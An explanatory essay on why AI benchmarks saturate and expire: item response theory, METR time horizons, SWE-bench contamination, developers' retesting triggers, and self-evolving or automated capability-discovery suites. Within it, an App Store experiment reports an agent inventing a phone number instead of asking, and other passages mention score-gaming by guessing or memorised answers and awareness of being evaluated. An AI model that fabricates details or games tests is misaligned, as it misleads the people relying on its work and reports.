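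Adding more items of the same difficulty is inefficient, because it would take about 10,100 of them to bring the error at θ = 4 back down to 0.13. Ten new items with b = 4 would give ten times as much information about this system as the original hundred.

Items with high discrimination lose their information most abruptly. An item with a = 3 gives four times as much information at θ = 0 as one with a = 1.5, but only about a hundredth as much at θ = 4. A suite made entirely of such items can go from excellent to nearly useless in one generation of systems.

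### Floors and wrong answer keys

The formula is symmetrical, so items that are much too hard give as little information as items that are much too easy. The loss of information on hard items is called the floor effect. A system with θ = −4 passes 0.25 percent of the items in the example, and one with θ = −2.5 passes 2.3 percent. The second system is about nine times as likely to pass any given item, but a single run of 100 items could easily give scores of 0 and 1. A row of zeros on a very hard suite is therefore weak evidence about whether systems are improving.

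Wrong answer keys limit scores to below 100 percent, and as systems improve, the remaining failures increasingly reflect errors in the key. Suppose that 25 of a suite's 500 items reject correct answers. A system that passes 80 percent of the 475 sound items fails 95 of them and the 25 faulty ones, so errors in the key cause about a fifth of its failures. A system that passes 99 percent of the sound items fails about 5 of them and the same 25 faulty ones, so errors in the key cause more than 80 percent of its failures.

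Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to have stopped being informative. OpenAI reports that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. Its audit found about 82 flawed tasks among the 500, so a system that passed every other task and none of those would score 83.6 percent. A system can sometimes score higher by guessing what a faulty test requires or remembering it from training, but skill alone wouldn't explain a score well above 83.6 percent.

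### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study so far, examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, with 14 of those rated very high. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't include matching human performance, because a benchmark can still separate systems that are all better than people.

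Their index compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is 1 if the five systems are tied and close to 0 if they are far apart.

The results depend heavily on how one calculates SE. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so a 500-item suite counts as having about 22. If its top score is 81 percent and its fifth is 78, S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With the full 500 items in the formula, S is 0.25, which is low. The two methods rank the 60 benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but they place only 18.3 percent of them in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence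 of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also has no term for how high the scores are. Five systems tied at 30 percent get the same S as five tied at a much higher level, if the scores are identical or the uncertainty is negligible. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie at a low level stagnation, and point out that such a benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of system arrives. In practice they find stagnation hard to tell apart from a tie near the ceiling, because nobody knows exactly where most benchmarks' ceilings are.

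Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, although this simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more items reduce the standard error and so increase R, but size is also a real advantage because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

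Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation. Their evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The conclusion is still plausible, because systems can improve until the items are easy even if the test data never leaks.

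Saturation on a well-made test can mean that systems have mastered the task, in which case the benchmark has served its purpose.

### The upper limit of METR's time-horizon suite

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, and in 2026 it ran out of hard tasks. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. METR calculates it with a version of the item response formula:

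P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The task's human completion time, t, determines its difficulty. The horizon, h, is the system's ability expressed as a length of time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find h, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including many that the system fails.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, METR was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a confidence interval that the newsletter Understanding AI gives as 5 to 66 hours. The system had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

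With so few informative tasks, the estimate depended increasingly on assumptions. In a March note on these assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the system's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and removing them let the curve fall more steeply and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length. An estimate of how a system does on tasks that take a person 12 hours should hardly depend on its mistakes on tasks that take a person 12 minutes, but a suite with few long tasks provides little else to base the estimate on.

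The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR found that 80 percent of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best systems. People and AI systems also don't always find the same tasks hard. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at about a third on every attempt and failed at another third on every attempt.

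On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. METR published an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

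At that rate, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps a suite useful for another 3.6 months, and making them ten times as long keeps it useful for about another year. Long tasks are also slow and expensive to write and to test on people, so the suite's developers have to do more work in less time with each extension.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would change every horizon by the same proportion, so the doubling time would stay the same.

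Equal steps on the chart may still not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

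The same problem already affects a related suite, which measures what systems can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to saturating it, and estimates Astra's time horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is precise enough to show that Astra had far exceeded an earlier forecast of 7 minutes by 2028, but too wide to compare Astra with another system of similar strength.

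### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed because of flaws in the suite, whose tests rejected correct solutions and whose answers had leaked into training data. A similar slowdown could also have occurred if AI systems were approaching the limit of their programming ability.

Of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit, 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow because they required implementation details the task never specified, like the function name in the Pylint example. Another 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide because they checked for features the task didn't mention. For one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in one function, but the task description covered only one of them. AI systems often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed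 the other two.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other systems about every task in the suite. GPT-5 was given the published fix and had 15 turns to find out whether the other system could reproduce it. Another system checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three systems tested could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from the task's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change along with the programmer's comment above it, word for word.

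The two faults reinforce each other, because on tasks with narrow tests a model's score can depend more on whether it has seen the answer than on how well it can repair the code.

OpenAI goes further and says that improvements on the suite no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because a system that can recite a fix might have solved the problem without remembering it, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many passes depended on memory. But OpenAI was right to stop using the suite to compare the best systems, because a gain of a few points could have come from either memory or better ability. Epoch AI still runs the suite but labels it "Flawed".

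This was a problem for OpenAI's risk management as well as its marketing, because the company describes tracking and forecasting software-engineering ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

### Telling contamination from skill

Suppose a system can solve 60 percent of a suite's items through skill and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the suite. It will score 68 percent on the suite but only 60 percent on newly written items of the same difficulty, and this gap would reveal the memorisation. With 500 old and 500 new items, the gap is 2.6 times its standard error, but with only 100 new items it is 1.5 times, which could easily be chance.

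The new items might also be harder. To check, an evaluator can give both sets to an older system whose training ended before the suite came out. If that system does equally well on both, a newer system's lower score on the new items is more likely to come from its exposure to the original ones.

Suites that contain both public and private items allow a quicker check for contamination. METR recalculated its time horizons using only the private tasks, about 85 percent of the total. Most results changed by 5 to 10 percent, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the high scores were legitimate, although the drop looks like contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the gap came from five long public machine-learning problems that ask for code that runs faster or performs better, and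 Opus 4.6 was unusually good at that kind of work elsewhere. METR thinks the episode shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon when the suite is nearly saturated.

### Optimisation without a leak

A system can become good at a suite without seeing its items. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if a task is specified precisely enough to be a benchmark, developers can also optimise for it. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both need large numbers of tasks with automatic scoring. Some platforms, such as Harbor, serve both purposes. Held-out items may then closely resemble the training tasks even if nobody has copied anything.

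Incentives can also favour habits that raise scores but make a system worse to use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a system that always guesses on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing can't lower the score on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, but it is harmful when a doctor needs to know that the system is unsure. People and companies can optimise for scores through many small decisions, just as a self-modifying agent does when it keeps whichever changes raise its score.

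New items in the same style won't expose such optimisation, because the system has learned that style. The evaluator also needs tasks that call for the same skill in a different form. In this invented example, three systems have the same score on a suite of small bug fixes:

| System | Original suite | New items, same style | Bug fixes in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the answers | 80% | 60% | 58% |
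| Has trained heavily on similar tasks | 80% | 79% | 58% |
| Is better at fixing bugs in general | 80% | 79% | 76% |

The second system can fix bugs that come with a clear description and a complete set of tests, which some users will find valuable, but its 80 percent score does not measure bug fixing in general. A sensible developer who wants systems to be good at programming will train them on programming tasks, so some optimisation is unavoidable and not a sign of cheating.

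Replacement suites also move toward saturation. Kapoor and colleagues note that SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, Terminal-Bench and METR's horizon suite all had successors within two years, and that some of those successors are already approaching their limits.

### When a result needs renewing

Expiry differs from the other three problems because the original result may have been accurate, but it describes a system that has since changed. A developer may have trained the network further, given it new tools or raised its token limit after the score was published. The result can become outdated even if the network hasn't changed, as when users discover a better way to prompt it.

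Developers' safety policies have used several triggers to decide when a result is too old. The companies revise these policies often, so the date of each rule matters:

- **Anthropic.** Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a new system was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant a gain on automated tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.)
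- **Google DeepMind.** The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a doubling of effective compute as one trigger. The version of April 2025 instead covered new frontier systems, significant changes in how an existing system is deployed, and minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.
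- **The European Union.** The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers that sign it set trigger points for lighter evaluations, based on things like training compute, stages of development and access to tools. It also requires an updated report on a developer's most capable systems at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for systems whose capabilities haven't changed.

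Each type of trigger leaves some changes out.

| Trigger | Detects well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | A much larger training run | New tools, a better scaffold, or more reasoning at the time of use |
| Elapsed time | The slow accumulation of small changes | A large change soon after the last test |
| Gain in measured capability | Broad improvements, whatever their cause | Gains on saturated tests and in abilities that no test covers |
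| Change in deployment | New tools or wider access introduced by the developer | New ways of using the same system, discovered by its users |

A trigger based only on pretraining compute would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, which had almost identical pretraining losses. A trigger based on any training compute would also miss a better scaffold, since switching scaffolds requires no training.

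Retesting on a fixed schedule eventually catches such changes, but the right interval depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. An interval that seemed cautious when progress was slower now allows a large change between tests.

Capability triggers seem the most direct, but they are partly circular because the developer needs a measurement to decide whether a new one is necessary. Anthropic's fourfold rule depended on automated tests, and if those tests are saturated, a large gain may not show up in the scores. On the 100-item suite above, a system that improves from θ = 4 to θ = 5 passes only 0.2 more items on average. The EU code's exception for unchanged capabilities raises a similar difficulty, because the developer needs some kind of evaluation to find out whether they have changed.

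The choice of which earlier version to use as the baseline also matters. If a developer compares each update only with the one before it, six updates that each increase effective compute by 30 percent never reach a fourfold threshold, even though together they increase it 4.8-fold. Anthropic's rule avoided this by comparing a system with the last one that was fully assessed.

The best policy is probably to retest when any one of these triggers applies. But no schedule based on the developer's own changes can be timed to catch abilities that appear in an unchanged system under unchanged conditions only because somebody tries something new.

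### What a saturated suite is still good for

A saturated suite can still detect lost abilities. On the 100-item suite, a system with θ = 4 fails three or more items only about 2 times in 1,000. If it fails ten after an update, something has almost certainly gone wrong. Developers can therefore use old suites to check that an updated system, or a faster and cheaper version of it, still works. But the suite detects only large losses. A fall from θ = 5 to θ = 4 would usually leave the score at 100, and the suite can't detect the loss of an ability it never tested.

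A saturated suite can't support a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, because such claims usually rely on the system failing tests. For example, a developer might argue that a system can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it fails at simpler steps that any such attack would require. Once the system passes those steps, the suite no longer gives any reason to think that it can't carry out the attack. The passes don't prove that it can, since the whole attack may be much harder than its parts.

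The four problems affect such claims differently. Contamination and optimisation usually raise scores, so a low score is still decent evidence of a weakness. Faulty answer keys lower scores, which makes failures less convincing. Floor effects do too, because if the items are much harder than the dangerous task itself, a system could fail every item and still be able to do the harm. Expiry can undermine even a well-founded conclusion, because a system that lacked an ability in March may have gained it through an update in June.

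## Tests that search beyond a fixed task list

Rerunning an old suite can't reveal an ability that none of its items requires. To find such abilities, evaluators can generate new tasks automatically, compare the inner workings of two networks, or give an AI system real work and read the record of what it did. These methods search more widely than a fixed list of items, but each also has fixed parts that limit what it can find.

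### A suite that rewrites its tasks

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, built CUA-SEE to keep a suite difficult as AI systems improve. It tests computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop programs by clicking and typing. It started from 100 tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark, covering eight programs such as the Chrome browser and the GIMP image editor. It then went through four rounds of rewriting, each based on results from the round before:

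1. Agents attempt all 100 tasks, with a limit of 50 actions per task. The software sets aside runs spoiled by a faulty setup.
2. The software sorts the tasks by how three of the agents did, which separates tasks that all three solve from tasks that only some of them solve.
3. GPT-5.5 rewrites the tasks to be harder or to use more of a program's features, but keeps the central demand of each original.
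4. GPT-5.5 also writes scoring checks that give partial credit. A separate agent independently works out a correct finished state, and the two sides review each other's work for missing or mistaken checks.

The output is a new suite with new scoring. Wang and colleagues ran five agents on every version. They used the results of Kimi, Gemini and Seed to guide the rewriting, but not those of Qwen or GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 wrote the new tasks and scoring checks.

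| Agent | Score on original tasks | Score in round 1 | Score in round 4 | Tasks fully solved in round 4 | Average actions in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 | 19% | 41.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 16% | 44.6 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 13% | 30.9 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 | 16% | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 18% | 31.9 |

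The average score fell from 60.6 in round 1 to 47.5 in round 4, so the tasks did get harder. The earlier drop, from the original tasks to round 1, is less clear because the original tasks used different scoring. The three guiding agents lost 16 to 24 points in that step, while the other two lost 12 and 13.5. The guiding agents started with higher scores, which had more room to fall, but tasks designed around what certain agents do well on also tend to lower those agents' scores the most. Ranking the two groups together may therefore be unfair to the agents that guided the rewriting.

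As the tasks got harder, the gap between the best and worst overall scores shrank from 21 points on the original tasks to less than 10 in round 4. Wang and colleagues say that the tasks are now closer to the agents' limits, and that scores within single programs differ widely in ways the overall averages don't show. GPT-5.5, for example, had the lowest overall score in round 4 but the highest scores in the VLC media player and the VS Code editor.

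The 50-action limit also matters more as tasks get longer. In round 4 Qwen averaged 47.1 actions per task, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit, and its score partly reflects that. The automatic scoring also adds some error. People who checked 400 of Kimi's runs agreed with the automatic scoring 84 percent of the time.

The round 4 tasks use 464 distinct program operations, up from 127 in the original suite. CUA-SEE can therefore reveal an innovation, such as skill with a feature that OSWorld never tested. But Wang and colleagues fixed the list of program features and the seven scales for rating a task's demands in advance, and every new task fits that scheme. If copies of an agent began to cooperate, the scheme would have no category for it, and someone would have to notice it in the recordings.

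A separate branch of CUA-SEE writes tasks for one agent at a time. It raises one kind of demand after a clean pass and lowers that demand after a clean failure, to narrow down where the agent starts to fail. In one case, Gemini did most of a GIMP task correctly, and the next version isolated the step of setting an exact opacity. These tasks are useful for describing one agent's limits, but not for ranking agents, because each agent gets a different test.

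### One AI system that tests another

CUA-SEE needs a good set of human-written tasks to start from. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method that needs only a few trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", though the same model can fill both roles.

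The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and scoring code. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject then attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

When GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new task families at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but it left "dog" in place when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search was far from running out of new tasks.

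Human reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched the reviewers' judgements of the answers, but they were slightly too high and matched least well on the hardest tasks. That is a serious weakness in a search for new capabilities, because a surprising success is most likely on a hard task.

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is 7 units tall (a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top), but the side view is only 5 units tall, so no solid could have both views. GPT-4o described a square pyramid, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

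The choice of scientist also affects the results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new families, more than twice as many as in the earlier run. Some were much stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. GPT-4o was the subject in both runs, so the number of discovered tasks is a poor measure of what the subject can do.

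This kind of search can find innovations that no benchmark designer has listed. However, the scientist's knowledge, its judgement of what is interesting, and the test format all stay fixed. The subject gets one text prompt and gives one reply, so the search cannot find the earlier example of agents that leave one another notes on a shared disk.

Later systems changed how the search chooses its tasks. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 problems. To reduce the amount of testing, the method places similar capabilities close together on a map and assumes that neighbours have similar scores. It then tests the capability whose estimated score is most uncertain.

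This saves money but can miss isolated abilities. If a system does badly on every neighbouring topic, the method predicts that it will also do badly on the topic between them, and may never test it. The precision of these estimates depends mainly on how close the earlier tests were to the topic, and much less on their results. A surprising score therefore does little by itself to prompt more tests in the same area.

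*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes the networks as well as the tasks. It merges the weights of existing networks to make new ones, while a larger language model writes new tasks for them. The program discards any task that none of the networks solves. This removes impossible tasks, but also tasks that are slightly too hard for the current networks, which would be the best ones for detecting the next advance.

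Dai and colleagues report that groups of eight small networks covered more benchmark questions than one much larger network, by 10.2 percent on average. A group covers a question if any member answers it correctly, so it has eight chances at each one. When a single small network also got eight attempts, the groups' advantage over it was only 2.0 percent. Most of the difference therefore came from the extra attempts rather than from skills the search had discovered.

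### Comparing networks from the inside

All these methods depend on what an AI system does when it gets a task. Researchers can also look for differences between two networks by comparing their internal activity, which they call model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that earlier work mostly compared a network with a further-trained version of itself. For example, Anthropic used diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how its awareness of being evaluated developed during training.

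To compare networks with different designs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the same texts through two of them and recorded 100 million pairs of activity patterns from the middle layers. They then trained a crosscoder, a tool introduced in 2024, to rebuild both sets of patterns from a shared dictionary of features. A feature is a direction in a network's activity that ideally stands for one concept.

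If the crosscoder uses a feature to rebuild one network's activity but not the other's, the feature may mark a real difference. The usual measure for a feature's share in network A is

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖),

where ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖ are the feature's strengths in rebuilding the two networks. R is 1 if only A needs the feature and 0.5 if both need it equally. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features. In a comparison of Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each network, which forces R to be exactly 1 or 0 there.

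The researchers did not specify which differences the crosscoder should look for. It found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers tested these features by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature while the model generates text. Steering the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off.

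Reserving places for differences also produces more false alarms, because the places exist no matter how similar the networks are. In an experiment with artificial data, where the true differences were known, the new design found more of them but wrongly flagged more shared concepts as differences. That trade is reasonable if evaluators treat flagged features as things to investigate rather than as findings.

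This method can detect novelty that doesn't show up in any item's result, such as a new way of making the same repairs, if a feature involved in it appears. The crosscoder can find a feature that nobody has a concept for yet, although people need a concept to describe it. So in principle, the method could detect any of the three kinds of novelty.

Its fixed parts are the texts, the layers it examines, the size of the dictionary, and the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. If none of the texts involves concurrency faults, a feature for them may never activate. A new tool or a shared disk changes the AI system without changing the network, so comparing networks won't reveal it. The published examples are of attitudes and refusals rather than skills, and a network can have a feature for a concept without being able to do anything useful with it.

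### An app in Apple's App Store

Kapoor and colleagues rely much more on human readers. In their open-world evaluations, an agent attempts a long real-world task, people help it past incidental obstacles, and experts study the logs. The first experiment in their CRUX series tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review that publication requires than in the programming.

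The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw, a virtual Mac, and email, GitHub and Apple accounts. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was taking part in an evaluation. Knowing this could distort a test of how an agent chooses to behave, but a published app still shows that the agent can publish one.

In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied, which the setup prompted it to do every five minutes. Preparing the experiment took eight hours of human work and another $50.

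People intervened five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's security rules, the evaluators' own approval before release, or a scaffold crash. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After the team prompted it, the agent found a stored access key and continued.

The logs also showed behavior that the final success alone would not have revealed. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. While it waited for Apple, it cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour, without being told to, by passing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshot had visible formatting errors, but Apple approved it.

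Because people read the logs, this method can detect any kind of novelty, including emergence. Delegation to helper agents would count as emergence for an observer who had no concept of a team. For Kapoor and colleagues, it was at most an innovation, because they had set up a helper agent themselves.

The task and the scaffold stay fixed during a run, and readers can notice only what they have the time and expertise to recognise. Logs from such tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so something important may go unread. A single run also provides only best-case evidence. Apple raised no objections to this app, for example, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

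### A new suite for robots

Informal use can reveal an ability before a good suite exists to test it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it emphasised coding, long tasks and computer use. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee then connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Other users soon posted videos of it slicing cucumbers and moving blocks.

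In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a suite for this domain, which ordinary language-model suites had left out. Specific tests came after open observation, as Stepney and Hickinbotham recommend. In the suite, language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each AI system practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

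The best system, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine systems got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and that Astra also "aced" tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. If "aced" means ten out of ten, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. No system got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher episodes, the nine systems put away five dishes in total.

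The score also depends on the robot's software. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, while the language model wrote code to direct it. Anthropic found in its own tests that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment in which better control tools raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, with no change to the network.

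The choice of tasks can matter as much. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated robot tasks, even though it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra had the highest average because enough of the tasks required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. A few more precision tasks might have put another system first.

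Robot control is an innovation for an observer whose suites covered only text, code and computer use, because it adds a new variable of a familiar type. Later gains in robot control are variation. For example, on Artificial Analysis's suite, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 with partial credit and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0.

### Linking an old suite to a new one

New tasks make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose one AI system scored 62 percent on last year's suite and its successor scores 57 percent on this year's. The successor may be worse, or the new suite may be harder. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation and say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank AI systems. For suites with many scored items, psychometrics has a method called linking, in which the new suite keeps some of the old items. Evaluators then use these anchor items to put scores from both suites on one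 scale.

Linking is necessary because the item response formula depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Evaluators often set it at the average ability of the systems they tested. If this year's systems are stronger, the same items will seem easier on the new scale. In this invented example, all items have a discrimination of 1, and three of them appear in both suites:

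| Anchor item | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −2.4 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.6 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The average difference is 2.0, so adding 2.0 converts an ability on the new scale to the old one. If most items in each suite have a difficulty of 0 on that suite's own scale, a score of 62 percent means an ability of about 0.5 and a score of 57 percent means about 0.3. The successor's ability on the old scale is therefore 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3, which is 1.8 higher than its predecessor's, although its percentage score is lower.

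The link fails if the anchors no longer measure the same ability. Suppose the answer to item C has leaked into the newer systems' training data, which makes the item look much easier, with a new difficulty of −3.5. The difference for C becomes 5.0, which clearly differs from the other two, so the evaluator can drop C.

If the answers to all three anchors leak and every anchor looks 1.5 easier, the differences become 3.4, 3.6 and 3.5. They still agree, so nothing looks wrong, but the link now puts the successor at about 3.8, of which 1.5 comes from memory. Keeping anchors private makes leaks less likely. Anchors also become useless once they saturate.

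Unchanged AI systems can serve as a link instead of unchanged items. GPT-5.5 rewrote CUA-SEE's tasks in every round, so they can't act as anchor items, even though each one kept its original's central demand. But the same five agents took every round. If their average scores are treated as pass rates on items with a discrimination of 1, the tasks became harder between rounds 1 and 4 by

ln(0.606/0.394) − ln(0.475/0.525) ≈ 0.53.

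Evaluators could adjust a newer agent's round 4 result by this amount to estimate how it would have done in round 1. This works only while the old agents remain available and unchanged.

Discovered tasks can also be reused as fixed test items. Lu and colleagues found 1,330 task families using GPT-4o, then ran them on a smaller model, Llama3-8B, with the same instructions and scoring. The two models' results are directly comparable, but the scientist model had adjusted the tasks to GPT-4o's level, so some may have been far too hard for Llama3-8B.

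Linking suites doesn't allow comparisons between them on an ability that only one of them measures. Anchors from a coding suite may show that two AI systems are equally good at repairing programs, but not which is better at loading a dishwasher. Robot control needs its own score, which can be tracked only from the first suite that tests it.
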